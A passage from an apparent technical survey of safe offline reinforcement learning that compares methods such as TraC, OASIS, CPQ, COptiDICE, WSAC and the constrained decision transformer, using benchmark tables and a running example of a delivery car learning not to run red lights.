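Deleting individual steps avoids the problem, because if every remaining state-action pair has zero cost, any combination of them does too. Li, Misra and colleagues used this method to test their result that a sufficiently pessimistic learner stays safe when its data covers only safe states. They removed every transition with a non-zero cost from 16 SafetyGymnasium logs, which covered two robots, four kinds of task and two levels of difficulty. They then trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest without changing either algorithm.

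Neither algorithm used a cost limit. To compare the results with the benchmark's, the researchers divided each policy's cost return by 34.29, which matches the benchmark's averaging over three limits. The table shows the mean normalized cost for each kind of task. The last column uses the benchmark's best method for each task, excluding imitation.

| Task | ATAC, costly steps deleted | PSPI, costly steps deleted | Best benchmark method |
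|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.51 |
| Goal | 1.31 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Push | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Circle | 4.68 | 4.29 | 1.50 |

ATAC met the limit on 9 of the 16 tasks, PSPI on 6 and the best benchmark method on 7. This is a respectable result for algorithms with no safety mechanism, but on the twelve tasks other than Circle they earned less reward, averaging about 0.22 and 0.21 compared with 0.28 for the best benchmark method. As in their tests with wrong rewards, the researchers tried several levels of pessimism and reported the best, here judged by measured reward and cost. They chose the benchmark methods by the same rule.

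The policies did not achieve the near-zero cost that the theory predicts. On the tasks other than Circle, ATAC's average of 1.04 corresponds to a cost return of about 36 per episode, even though its data contained no costly steps. The policies must have left the support of the filtered log. They count as nearly safe only because the benchmark's safety threshold allows a fair amount of harm.

Li, Misra and colleagues suspect that the Circle logs are hard to learn from, since other methods also struggled with them. That cannot be the full explanation, because the constrained decision transformer reached a cost of 0.69 on the easier task for the point robot, while ATAC reached 2.79 and PSPI 2.39.

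Extrapolation error may be part of the cause. Fast circling leads toward the boundary of the permitted area, so deleting the unsafe states leaves many recorded paths that approach the boundary at speed and end there. In theory, a pessimistic learner gives the missing states beyond the boundary the lowest possible value, but a neural network estimates their value partly from very similar states just inside it, where the reward is high. Nobody has tested this explanation, but comparing the networks' estimates on both sides of the boundary would be easy.

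### What deletion loses

A whole-trajectory filter discards safe behavior along with unsafe behavior. If a courier runs three lights on a 200-step trip and the limit is two, the filter discards 197 harmless steps. Deleting only the steps that have a cost keeps those 197, but either method may remove examples of recovery from danger. Suppose every step a car spends in the oncoming lane has a cost of 1. Deleting those steps also deletes the driver's steering back into the right lane, so the trained car has no example to follow if it drifts across the line.

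Deletion can also make a dangerous action look safer. Suppose the firm assigns a cost only to collisions, and 5 of its 800 red-light crossings ended in one. The filter removes those 5 and keeps the other 795. Running a red light is still well inside the data's support, but none of the crossings left in the log ends in a collision. Deleting steps that carry a cost therefore works only when the cost label marks the dangerous action itself, not just its occasional bad outcomes.

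Removing unsafe data, even with perfect labels, leaves the learner with no evidence of where the harm was. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, note that if an agent never observes unsafe transitions, its value function doesn't distinguish safe behavior from risky behavior. In the remaining data, an action that an engineer deleted as dangerous looks the same as one that nobody tried, and the network may overestimate the value of either.

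Their remedy is to tie the value estimates to a policy fitted to safe data. They first train a behavior policy $\pi_b$ to imitate transitions that avoid unsafe states. They then mix in a small probability of every action to get a smoothed policy $\tilde\pi_b$, and replace the maximum in the Bellman update with a weighted average:

$$y=r+\gamma\lambda\ln\sum_{a}\tilde\pi_b(a\mid s')\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s',a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

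The number $\lambda$ sets how closely the learner follows the safe policy. The resulting policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $\tilde\pi_b(a\mid s)\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)$.

Suppose that at the red light the smoothed policy stops with probability 0.99 and drives on with probability 0.01, and that $\lambda=1$. If the network wrongly assigns driving on a value 1 higher than stopping, the car runs 2.7 percent of the lights. If the error is 5, it runs 60 percent. The safe policy makes the deleted action unlikely but not impossible, so a large enough extrapolation error can still make it common.

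Lim and colleagues write that the fitted policy "does not strictly guarantee safety during rollouts", since imitation may give some probability to behavior outside the safe data. For offline learning, they therefore use the policy only as a constraint during training.

The method was tested on two small tasks, FrozenLake, a grid of 16 squares with holes to avoid, and CartPole, where the program balances a pole on a moving cart. On FrozenLake, the values of unsafe actions stayed at zero because the agent never tried them. Zero is low enough when the only reward is at the goal, but in a task where every step has a negative reward, it would make the untried actions look best. On CartPole, the method learned well with discrete actions, but it performed poorly with continuous actions and a policy fitted to data, the setting closest to learning to drive from a log. The paper attributes this to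 an inaccurate fit.

### Reweighting what is already there

An engineer can keep the unsafe trajectories and make training use the good ones more often. Giving each of the 200 stops in the firm's log a weight of 16 makes them count as 3,200 stops against 800 crossings. The behavior policy then stops 80 percent of the time instead of 20 percent. With the repaired reward, this has the same effect as reversing the counts, so discrete BCQ always stops and the stopping rate under CQL's penalized objective rises from 28 to 88 percent.

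Reweighting changes how frequent each behavior is in the log, but not which behaviors the log contains. It therefore has little effect on MOReL, which runs the red light with or without reweighting if doing so earns more reward.

Yao and colleagues tried weighting each trajectory by its reward and by how far its cost was from the limit. (The formula in their appendix gives more weight to trajectories far from the limit, including the most harmful ones, so its sign is probably a misprint.) Reweighting worked on a log with broad coverage but not on a tempting one, which had too few trajectories that were both safe and rewarding to emphasize.

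If only 2 of 1,000 trips are both safe and fast, each needs a weight of nearly 2,000 for the two to make up 80 percent of the training data. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is a common measure of how much information a weighted sample contains. It is about 308 for the log with 200 good examples and a weight of 16, but only about 3 for the log with 2. The learner would depend almost entirely on two trips and have little information about what to do anywhere else.

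Adding relabeled copies has a similar limitation. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) enlarges a log by repeatedly finding the closest safe Pareto trajectory and appending it. A Pareto trajectory is one that no other trajectory in the log beats on both reward and cost. The copies emphasize the best safe behavior in the log but cannot supply behavior that the log lacks.

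### Generating the missing data

Yao and colleagues' method, OASIS, produces new trajectories instead. Even if no complete trip in a log is both safe and fast, the log may contain short stretches of safe, fast driving that a generative model can learn to join. OASIS works in four steps.

1. A diffusion model learns from sequences of 32 logged states. Training adds random noise to a sequence and teaches a network to remove it, given the sequence's total reward and cost. In a quarter of cases the training hides those totals, so the network also learns to remove noise without them.
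2. Three further networks learn from the same log. An inverse dynamics model predicts which action led from one state to the next, and two others predict the reward and cost of each step.
3. To generate a sequence, the program takes a starting state from the log and fills the other positions with noise. It then removes the noise over 20 rounds, aiming for a cost set by the limit and a reward chosen from the range in the data.
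4. The inverse dynamics model fills in the actions, and the other networks label the rewards and costs. An ordinary BCQ-Lag learner trains on the result.

In each denoising round, the program combines the network's two predictions of the noise:

$$\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{without target}}+2\,\big(\epsilon_{\text{with target}}-\epsilon_{\text{without target}}\big)$$

The factor of 2 exaggerates the target's effect, pushing the sequence further toward low cost and high reward than the network's own prediction would.

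Yao and colleagues tested OASIS on the same six tempting logs where imitation, BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag all exceeded the limit. They also trained BCQ-Lag on data from a simpler generator, a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE). This comparison separates the benefit of the diffusion model from that of synthetic data in general. The table shows normalized cost, with normalized reward in parentheses.

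| Task | BCQ-Lag on the original log | BCQ-Lag on CVAE data | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 1.96 (0.51) | 1.40 (0.25) | 0.79 (0.28) |
| CarRun | 2.31 (0.96) | 0.00 (0.88) | 0.02 (0.85) |
| DroneRun | 5.19 (0.76) | 2.80 (0.21) | 0.79 (0.13) |
| BallCircle | 2.62 (0.76) | 1.39 (0.49) | 0.45 (0.70) |
| CarCircle | 3.25 (0.79) | 1.77 (0.60) | 0.89 (0.76) |
| DroneCircle | 3.90 (0.88) | 3.31 (0.01) | 0.25 (0.60) |

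OASIS was the only method in the comparison with an average cost within the limit on all six tasks. The learner and the limit are the same in every column, so the improvement comes from the data. This strongly supports the diagnosis that a mismatch between the log and the desired policy causes much of the harm. The CVAE data led to violations on five tasks, and Yao and colleagues found that this generator produced almost the same trajectories whatever target they gave it.

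Safety reduced reward only slightly on CarCircle and BallCircle, but on DroneRun the policy earned less than a fifth of BCQ-Lag's reward. Some failures are also not visible in the averages. The standard deviations over three training runs are 0.54 on DroneRun and 0.59 on CarCircle, which is possible only if at least one run on each task exceeded the limit.

Yao and colleagues call OASIS robust to the number of denoising rounds, and its reward hardly changed when they used 10, 20 or 40. But its cost ranged from 0.45 to 0.99 on BallCircle and from 0.00 to 0.79 on BallRun, with no consistent direction. All of these costs are within the limit, though the highest is only just within it. The finding that a small amount of generated data is enough looks more solid. On BallCircle, OASIS still learned a good policy from a generated set less than 2 percent the size of the original log.

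They also derive a bound on the violation, which shrinks as the generated data approaches what the best safe policy would produce. The proof assumes that some target makes the generator's states resemble that policy's states, and that the inverse dynamics model recovers its actions. These are the properties most in doubt when the log has few good examples. The bound multiplies the errors by the same factor as their bound on the mismatch. With a factor of 200, a combined error of 0.1 allows an excess cost of 20.

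Generated data can bring back extrapolation error in another form. A diffusion model could produce a sequence in which a car at 60 km/h stops within five meters. The inverse dynamics model would still supply an action, such as full braking, and the cost model might label the stop as safe. A policy trained on this sequence could then learn to brake far too late. BCQ-Lag would not detect the mistake, because the impossible stop is part of its training data.

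Yao and colleagues acknowledge two limitations, training time and the difficulty of reaching zero violations from imperfect demonstrations. Training the generator took about four hours, compared with an hour and a half for the BCQ-Lag learner.

### Using unsafe trajectories as examples of what to avoid

All the methods above try to reduce the influence of unsafe trajectories. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025) instead uses them as negative examples. Its method, TraC, sorts the log into a desirable set, which contains the safe trajectories with the highest rewards, and an undesirable set, which contains every unsafe trajectory and the safe ones with the lowest rewards. Desirable trajectories with higher rewards get more weight, while all unsafe trajectories get full weight regardless of reward.

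TraC first trains an imitator on the entire log and keeps it as a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It then scores each trajectory by how much more likely the new policy is to take the logged actions than the reference was:

$$\psi(\tau)=\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the scale. The function $1/(1+e^{-\psi})$ turns the score into a probability that the trajectory is desirable. Training adjusts the policy so that these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

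Suppose a trip has a single decision and $\alpha=1$. The imitator of the firm's log runs the red light with probability 0.8. If the new policy does so with probability 0.2, running the light scores $\log(0.2/0.8)\approx-1.39$, which corresponds to a 20 percent chance of being desirable. Stopping gets the opposite score and an 80 percent chance. The policy has therefore learned to classify both correctly by changing its action probabilities, without a value function or a cost critic that could be wrong.

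The table compares TraC with the two imitators over all 38 benchmark tasks, again giving normalized cost with normalized reward in parentheses.

| Suite | BC-All | BC-Safe | TraC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 3.03 (0.46) | 0.75 (0.34) | 0.92 (0.40) |
| BulletSafetyGym | 3.36 (0.64) | 0.82 (0.52) | 0.52 (0.61) |
| MetaDrive | 2.06 (0.42) | 0.58 (0.18) | 0.55 (0.53) |

TraC stayed within the cost limit on every BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive task. In MetaDrive, it earned almost three times BC-Safe's reward at about the same cost, so the large loss of reward from filtering was avoidable there. In SafetyGymnasium, it earned slightly more reward than BC-Safe at a slightly higher cost.

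Much of this improvement may come from choosing the best safe trajectories. When Gong and colleagues trained on only the desirable set in three tasks, the policy earned high reward at fairly low cost, though using both sets worked best. Training on only the undesirable set gave very low reward and, on AntCircle, very high cost. Undesirable examples show a policy what to avoid, but most of the other ways it could behave are also bad.

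A label for a whole trajectory also does not separate its safe actions from its unsafe ones. If the limit is zero violations and a courier stops at nine red lights but runs the tenth, training discourages the nine stops too. Desirable trips with the same stops can correct this, but a tempting log has few such trips. Gong and colleagues tested TraC on the standard benchmark logs, which cover a wide range of behavior, so their results do not show whether it would work where reweighting failed.

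TraC still has to stay near the original log. When Gong and colleagues skipped pretraining the reference policy, the average cost on BulletSafetyGym rose from 0.52 to 2.71 and the reward fell from 0.61 to 0.12. The pretrained reference imitates the couriers' violations along with everything else they did, but without it the policy strays into less safe and less useful behavior.

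## How do cost limits correct a conservative learner?

The delivery firm can also leave its log alone and change what the learner optimizes. Suppose it adds a column with a cost of 1 for each crossing on red and 0 for each stop, and limits the expected cost at the junction to 0.1, or one crossing in ten arrivals. The usual approach trains a cost critic $Q_c(s,a)$, which estimates the future cost that follows an action, alongside the ordinary reward critic $Q_r(s,a)$. The policy then maximizes $Q_r-\lambda Q_c$, where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much a unit of cost counts against reward. Training keeps adjusting it:

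$$\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\max\big\{0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\hat C-\kappa)\big\}$$

Here $\hat C$ is the estimated cost of the current policy, $\kappa$ is the limit and $\eta$ is a step size. $\lambda$ rises while the estimate exceeds the limit, which lowers the value of crossing, and shrinks once the estimate falls below the limit, which gives reward more influence again.

BCQ-Lag adds this mechanism to BCQ. A generative model still proposes actions that resemble logged ones, and training favors proposals with a high $Q_r-\lambda Q_c$. Liu and colleagues tested a version that adjusts $\lambda$ with a standard PID controller, which responds to the current excess cost, the accumulated excess and how fast the excess is changing.

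The multiplier changes how BCQ ranks the proposed actions, but not which actions the generative model proposes. Since 80 percent of the couriers drove on, ten draws contain no stop 10.7 percent of the time. Unless BCQ's small adjustments can turn a crossing into a stop, the car runs at least 10.7 percent of lights however large $\lambda$ becomes. That is just over the limit, so $\lambda$ would rise forever. An eleventh draw lowers the minimum to 8.6 percent, which is within the limit. In discrete BCQ with a threshold of 0.3, stopping never passes the filter, so no multiplier can make the car stop.

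The same multiplier $\lambda$ applies in every state. If the car cannot comply with the limit at one junction, $\lambda$ keeps rising, and the car gives up more and more reward at all the other junctions to avoid small costs.

### More conservatism needs a larger multiplier

CQL's penalized objective shows how the multiplier competes with the pull of the log. With the repaired reward, stopping earns 10 and driving on earns 9, which the cost lowers to $9-\lambda$. The earlier formula for the rate of harm then gives

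$$p_{\text{harm}}=0.8-\frac{0.08\,(1+\lambda)}{\alpha}$$

and bringing this down to 0.1 requires

$$\lambda=8.75\,\alpha-1$$

The multiplier must reach 7.75 at $\alpha=1$ and 86.5 at $\alpha=10$. With very little conservatism it can stay at zero, because the repaired reward already favors stopping. Nearly all of the penalty therefore serves to counteract the learner's tendency to imitate the couriers.

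The multiplier also depends on what the log contains. If a share $b$ of the couriers drove on and doing so earns $\Delta$ more reward than stopping, the required value is

$$\lambda=\frac{2\alpha\,(b-\kappa)}{b\,(1-b)}+\Delta$$

whenever this is positive. At $\alpha=1$, with the repaired reward, it is only 0.25 if 20 percent of the couriers drove on, but about 179 if 99 percent did.

The multiplier takes time to grow large. Suppose $\eta=0.1$, the cost estimates are exact and the policy adapts fully after each update. The crossing rate then falls below 20 percent after about 230 updates at $\alpha=1$, but only after about 2,400 at $\alpha=10$. An engineer who strengthens conservatism to reduce extrapolation error but trains only as long as before may end up with a car that runs more lights.

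### Why small errors in the cost critic matter

Cost estimates need to be accurate in absolute terms, as *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) also points out. Suppose the cost estimate at the junction is always 0.05 too low, with $\alpha=1$. The multiplier settles where the estimate equals the limit of 0.1, so the true crossing rate is 15 percent, 1.5 times the limit. If the estimate is 0.62 too low, it meets the limit from the start, so the multiplier stays at zero and the car runs 72 percent of lights.

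If the estimate is 0.12 too high, even a car that always stops has an estimated cost of 0.12, so the multiplier keeps rising. Eventually the learner accepts any loss of reward to lower the estimate slightly, which on a real route could mean never approaching a junction.

An overestimate as large as the limit is enough to cause this paralysis, so the stricter the limit, the smaller the error needed. The benchmark's strictest limit for SafetyGymnasium is 20, or 0.02 per step in an episode of 1,000 steps. If the critic overestimates the cost of each step by 0.02, the policy has no budget left. An underestimate of the same size lets the policy incur twice the permitted cost. Such errors are likely because bootstrapping lets small ones accumulate.

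As with reward, errors in the cost estimate are dangerous even when they average out to zero, because the policy tends to select actions whose cost the critic underestimates. A large multiplier also lets these errors override real differences in reward. At $\lambda=86.5$, an error of 0.1 in the cost estimate counts as much as 8.65 units of reward.

### Choosing the multiplier from a short list

One way to prevent runaway growth is to allow only a few values of $\lambda$. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a bandit algorithm, which learns by repeated trial which of several options works best. In each round it picks a value, and the program replaces the logged rewards with

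$$r'=r-\lambda\big(c-(1-\gamma)\kappa\big)$$

An ordinary offline algorithm then trains on the relabeled log for a small number of steps. In tests on benchmark tasks, two values already worked well, and more than five added little. The method did well even under small cost limits.

In its theoretical form, the method returns a mixture of policies. Suppose the list of $\lambda$ values contains 0 and 10. At $\alpha=1$, a car trained with $\lambda=0$ runs 72 percent of lights and one trained with $\lambda=10$ runs none. Using the $\lambda=0$ policy on 14 percent of trips and the $\lambda=10$ policy on the rest meets the limit on average, but the trips that use the $\lambda=0$ policy are no safer than before.

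The largest value of $\lambda$ on the list still has to be large enough. At $\alpha=10$, a car trained with $\lambda=10$ runs 71 percent of lights. Chemingui and colleagues argue that a solution with a positive multiplier remains a solution if the multiplier is set to 1, but this is not true in general. For example, if crossing earned 5 more than stopping, a learner that maximized $r-\lambda c$ with $\lambda=1$ would run every light.

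The method avoids a separate procedure for evaluating each policy's cost, which its developers consider unstable and computationally demanding. However, its theory still assumes that the offline algorithm's value estimates are right on average, so consistently underestimating cost would remain a problem.

### CPQ treats unfamiliar actions as costly

In *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Haoran Xu, Xianyuan Zhan and Xiangyu Zhu criticize combining a cost limit with a distance limit, because a policy may be unable to satisfy both if the log contains unsafe behavior. At the junction, a policy that crosses 10 percent of the time has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 1.15 from the couriers' behavior. Any distance limit below 1.15 therefore rules out every policy that meets the cost limit. In their experiments, BEAR-Lag's two multipliers, one for cost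 and one for distance, rose alternately, which weakened the influence of reward.

Their alternative, CPQ, has no explicit distance limit. It first trains a generative model to recognize unfamiliar actions. The model compresses each action into a code, and CPQ flags the action if its code is too unlike those of logged actions. Training then raises the estimated cost of the flagged actions:

$$\min_{Q_c}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\big(Q_c(s,a)-\hat y_c(s,a)\big)^2\Big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big]$$

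where $\hat y_c$ is the Bellman target for cost and $\nu$ produces the flagged actions. The weight $\alpha$ adjusts itself until their cost reaches about 1.5 times the limit.

Next, CPQ changes the Bellman update for reward so that only actions with an acceptable estimated cost contribute:

$$Q_r(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',\,a'\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big\{Q_c(s',a')\le\kappa\big\}\,Q_r(s',a')\Big]$$

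The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so an action that fails the test gets a value of 0. Finally, the policy maximizes reward values under the same test.

At the junction, driving on has a cost of 1, which exceeds the limit, while stopping stays within the limit and keeps its value of 10. The car therefore stops every time, even though 80 percent of the couriers drove on. CPQ doesn't need the multiplier of 7.75, because the frequency of an action doesn't matter once the action counts as familiar.

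CPQ thus uses the same test to avoid actions known to be harmful and actions with too little evidence to judge. The swerve and the safe side street both receive a cost of about 0.15, though the swerve ends in a crash and the side street harms nobody. The cost no longer measures expected harm, and an engineer who reads it that way will overestimate the danger of the side street.

The test can also leave the car with no action that passes. If only 2 of 1,000 couriers had stopped, CPQ might flag stopping as unfamiliar. Both stopping and driving on would then fail the test, so all values at the light would be zero and the policy would have no basis for choosing between them. The same could happen in an emergency, when the right maneuver is one that few drivers have needed.

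The Bellman update also passes high costs back to familiar actions that lead to flagged ones, which is useful if the car really would have to do something untested later. But a neural network raises the estimated cost of similar actions too. Xu, Zhan and Zhu found that subtracting a multiple of this distorted estimate from reward worked badly, so they use a pass-or-fail test instead. They also report that the policy's real cost was sometimes below the limit because the detector had wrongly flagged familiar actions.

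Safety also depends on two further assumptions. The first, which the paper states, is that rewards cannot be negative. If every move had a small negative reward, the forbidden actions would look best, because their value is set to zero. The second is that the learned estimate of cost is not too low. The theorem shows only that CPQ keeps this estimate within the limit, so the real cost could still exceed it.

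### COptiDICE reweights what the log contains

COptiDICE calculates how often a good policy would visit each state and take each action there. Let $d(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that a policy spends on a state-action pair, and $d^D(s,a)$ the corresponding share in the log. The method solves

$$\max_{d\ge0}\;\mathbb{E}_{d}[r]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{d}{d^D}\right)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{d}[c]\le\kappa$$

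where the function $f$ penalizes distance from the log. A further condition keeps the visits consistent, so that a policy leaves each state as often as it enters it. Without this, the solution could emphasize the safe end of a trip and ignore the steps that lead there.

The ratio $w=d/d^D$ is the weight of each logged pair. For the car to cross 10 percent of the time, each logged stop must have a weight of 4.5 and each logged crossing a weight of 0.125. A final step trains the policy to imitate the log with those weights. This resembles reweighting the couriers' stops by hand, except that an optimization with a cost limit chooses the weights. If $f(w)=(w-1)^2$, the penalty at this junction equals CQL's, and the multiplier must again reach 7.75.

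COptiDICE's advantage over BCQ-Lag is in how it is trained. BCQ-Lag has to adjust a policy, its critics and a multiplier at the same time, and each depends on the others. In its basic form, COptiDICE solves a single convex minimization instead, and it never needs the value of an action outside the log.

A finite log may understate a policy's cost, so COptiDICE applies the limit to an upper estimate. It reweights the logged samples to make the policy's cost as high as possible, while keeping the new distribution within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\epsilon$ from the original. For a policy that copies a log in which 5 percent of steps are costly, $\epsilon=0.01$ raises the estimate to about 8.4 percent and $\epsilon=0.1$ raises it to about 17 percent. These figures ignore the consistency condition.

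This guards against a harm that appears too rarely in the log, but not against one that never appears. If no crossing in the log ended in a collision, every reweighting of the log also contains no collisions. Someone also has to choose the value of $\epsilon$. A related method, CoinDICE, has a proof that links $\epsilon$ to a confidence level, but COptiDICE omits one of CoinDICE's optimizations.

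Lee and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 randomly generated decision problems with a cost limit of 0.1. In one set of tests, the behavior policy had a cost of 0.09, and staying near it improved both reward and compliance. In the other, the behavior policy had a cost of 0.11, and staying near it became a hindrance. Every baseline violated the limit severely, and only COptiDICE with its upper estimate generally met it.

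Lee and colleagues also trained CRR, an offline method that imitates logged actions with high estimated value, on reward alone. This is one of the few tests of a conservative learner given no information about harm. On simulated robots, CRR earned much more reward than plain imitation but did not reliably meet the cost limits. When they lowered the share of compliant trajectories in a walking robot's log from 80 to 50 and then 20 percent, both rewards and costs rose for every method, including CRR.

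Adding a cost critic and a multiplier to CRR did not solve the problem. On three robots, the constrained version had a lower cost than imitation but clearly less reward, and it still exceeded the cost limit when most of the logged data exceeded it.

### What can theory guarantee?

Safe-DPVI, the algorithm in *Doubly Pessimistic Algorithms for Strictly Safe Off-Policy Optimization* (Amani and Yang, 2021), has the strongest guarantee of the methods here. It limits the expected cost at every step and in every state, not only the total. It adds an uncertainty margin to each estimated cost and considers only policies that still meet the limit. Among these, it chooses the policy with the highest reward value after subtracting an uncertainty margin from that value.

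Suppose the cost margin at the junction is $1/\sqrt n$ for an action with $n$ examples. With 200 logged stops, the upper cost estimate for stopping is 0.07, below the limit of 0.1. The car may stop every time, or cross up to 3 percent of the time if crossing earns more reward. With only 50 logged stops, the estimate would be 0.14, and no policy based on the log would meet the limit.

Safe-DPVI then falls back on a policy that someone already knows to be safe, with known costs strictly below the limit in every state. Thanks to this fallback, the safety guarantee needs no assumption about coverage, provided that the uncertainty margins are valid. Poor coverage reduces reward instead. The bound on lost reward contains the factor

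$$2+\frac{2H}{\kappa-\kappa_0}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $\kappa_0$ the highest cost of the fallback policy at the step in question. For 20 steps, a limit of 0.1 and a fallback with no cost, the factor is 402. The comparable bound for PEVI, which has no cost limit, has a factor of 2.

Amani and Yang also prove that, for a class of problems with linear structure, the loss shrinks as data grows if the logged behavior explores widely enough. They tested the method by balancing a simulated pendulum, using data from behavior policies that were already safe, so the experiment does not show how the method performs on a log like the couriers'.

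*Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares the learned policy with a reference policy instead of a fixed limit. Wei, Peng and colleagues prove that their algorithm, WSAC, earns almost as much reward as the reference and is almost as safe, if the log covers the reference and the function classes can represent the true values closely enough. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples.

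The coverage requirement can be expressed as a number. For a reference policy with visit distribution $d^{\pi}$ and a log with distribution $\mu$, it is

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[\left(\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\right)^{2}\right]}$$

At the junction, a reference policy that always stops has a coverage number of 2.2. If only 1 courier in 1,000 had stopped, the coverage number would be 31.6, and reaching the same accuracy would take about 200 times as much data. The couriers' own policy has a coverage number of 1, so it always qualifies as a reference. But a car guaranteed only to be as safe as the couriers could still run 80 percent of lights.

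The theory also requires a large penalty. The guarantee allows an extra average cost per step of $1/((1-\gamma)\lambda)$, so with $\gamma=0.99$ the fixed penalty weight $\lambda$ must be 10,000 to reduce this to 0.01. WSAC applies the penalty only when the estimated cost exceeds the reference policy's.

Wei and colleagues conjecture that methods that adjust a multiplier may need much broader coverage. Each adjustment depends on the estimated cost of the current policy, so the log would have to cover every policy that training passes through, including dangerous ones. If they are right, a log with little harm in it can make BCQ-Lag less reliable, because its critic has few examples for learning the cost of harmful actions.

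In the WSAC paper's experiments, the method met the cost limit on all four benchmark tasks, with an average normalized cost of 0.51. On PointButton, however, its reward and cost (0.13 and 0.67) were almost the same as those from imitating safe trajectories (0.12 and 0.69).

### Giving the policy a cost budget

The constrained decision transformer (CDT) is a sequence model that predicts each action from recent history, the reward still to come and the cost still to come. It does not use a cost critic. In training, the reward and cost still to come are totals over the rest of the logged trajectory. At deployment, the user sets a desired return and a cost budget, and the program subtracts rewards and costs from them as they occur. The user can therefore change the budget without retraining the model.

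At the junction, a budget of 0 matches only the 200 stops, so an accurate model stops every time. This works because every crossing has a cost, whether or not it ends in a collision. If the firm recorded only collisions, and 5 of the 800 crossings had ended in one, a budget of 0 would match 795 crossings and 200 stops. The model would then cross 80 percent of the time, because a risky crossing that happened to avoid a collision would have the same recorded cost as a stop. Liu and colleagues report that CDT struggles in complex tasks with a lot of randomness.

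The two inputs can also conflict. If no logged trajectory combines the high return and low cost a user asks for, the model has to extrapolate. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* raises the more basic objection that CDT treats the budget as a target, like the desired return, although a cost limit is meant to be a ceiling. With a budget of 10, CDT imitates trips that cost about 10, even if trips that cost 3 were just as fast.

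The method's relabeling of safe trajectories, mentioned earlier, addresses this by adding each trip's unused budget to every step:

$$\hat C'_t=\hat C_t+\kappa-C(\tau)$$

where $\hat C_t$ is the cost still to come at step $t$ and $C(\tau)$ the trajectory's total cost. A trip that cost 3 under a limit of 10 now starts with a budget of 10 and ends with 7 unspent. In a simplified driving test with a penalty above a speed of 10, a model trained only on trips at exactly 10 kept overcorrecting and often broke the limit. The model trained on slower trips as well kept a margin.

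### Results on the benchmark

Liu and colleagues tested CPQ, COptiDICE and CDT on the same logs and with the same cost limits as BCQ-Lag, which exceeded the limit on most tasks. The table gives average normalized cost on the 23 tasks they selected, with normalized reward in parentheses.

| Suite | CPQ | COptiDICE | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 3.15 (0.36) | 1.54 (0.23) | 1.01 (0.48) |
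| BulletSafetyGym | 1.03 (0.17) | 2.86 (0.44) | 1.08 (0.66) |
| MetaDrive | 0.05 (−0.06) | 2.22 (0.55) | 0.59 (0.34) |
| Tasks within the limit | 11 of 23 | 7 of 23 | 13 of 23 |

CPQ far exceeded the cost limit on some tasks and stayed under it on others while earning little or no reward. On CarButton2, its cost was 12.51 times the limit. On the driving tasks, its cost was close to zero, but its reward was negative, meaning it earned less than the worst trajectory on record for those tasks, as a car that hardly moves might. Its results also varied within BulletSafetyGym, where its average cost was 1.03, but it had no cost or reward on AntCircle and a cost of 3.52 on DroneRun.

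COptiDICE's upper estimate worked less well on the three driving tasks than in the earlier tests. The method exceeded the cost limit on all three, and its average cost was slightly above the 2.09 of plain imitation.

CDT was the most consistent of the three. Its average cost was slightly above the limit in both robot suites, but its highest cost on any task was 1.78. On HalfCheetahVelocity, where BCQ-Lag had its highest cost, CDT earned a reward of 1.0 at a cost of 0.01 from the same log. Fast and safe running could clearly be learned from that data, so BCQ-Lag's violations on this task came from how it learned.

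Imitation of safe trajectories still met the limit more often than CDT, on 19 of the 23 tasks, but earned less reward in every suite. This makes the newer budget-based results harder to interpret. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision* reports meeting the limit on 35 of the 38 tasks, but it also trains only on safe trajectories, so the filtering probably explains part of that result. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* returns to learned critics, using their estimates of reward and cost to guide a sequence model during training. It reports better results than strong earlier methods across the 38 tasks.

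## Can a learner tell which states still allow a safe course?

A limit on average cost does not control where the cost occurs. Suppose a delivery route has ten junctions and the firm allows one crossing on red per trip. The car can meet this limit by stopping at nine junctions and always running the red light at the tenth to avoid the longest wait. The policy satisfies its constraint even if the tenth junction is outside a school.

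Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, call such a limit a soft constraint. They aim for a hard constraint, under which the policy does not break the rule in any state. In principle, setting the cost limit to zero would express this, but it is difficult to learn because a safe state then has an expected future cost of exactly 0, and a network that estimates 0.02 makes the state look unsafe. A limit of zero also gives no guidance in states where no policy can still avoid a violation.

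### The worst violation still to come

Their method, FISOR, borrows from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a part of control theory that works out from which states a system can stay safe. It starts with a violation function $h(s)$, which is positive if state $s$ breaks the rule and zero or negative otherwise. Two values follow from it:

$$V_h^{\pi}(s)=\max_t h(s_t)\qquad\qquad V_h^{*}(s)=\min_\pi V_h^{\pi}(s)$$

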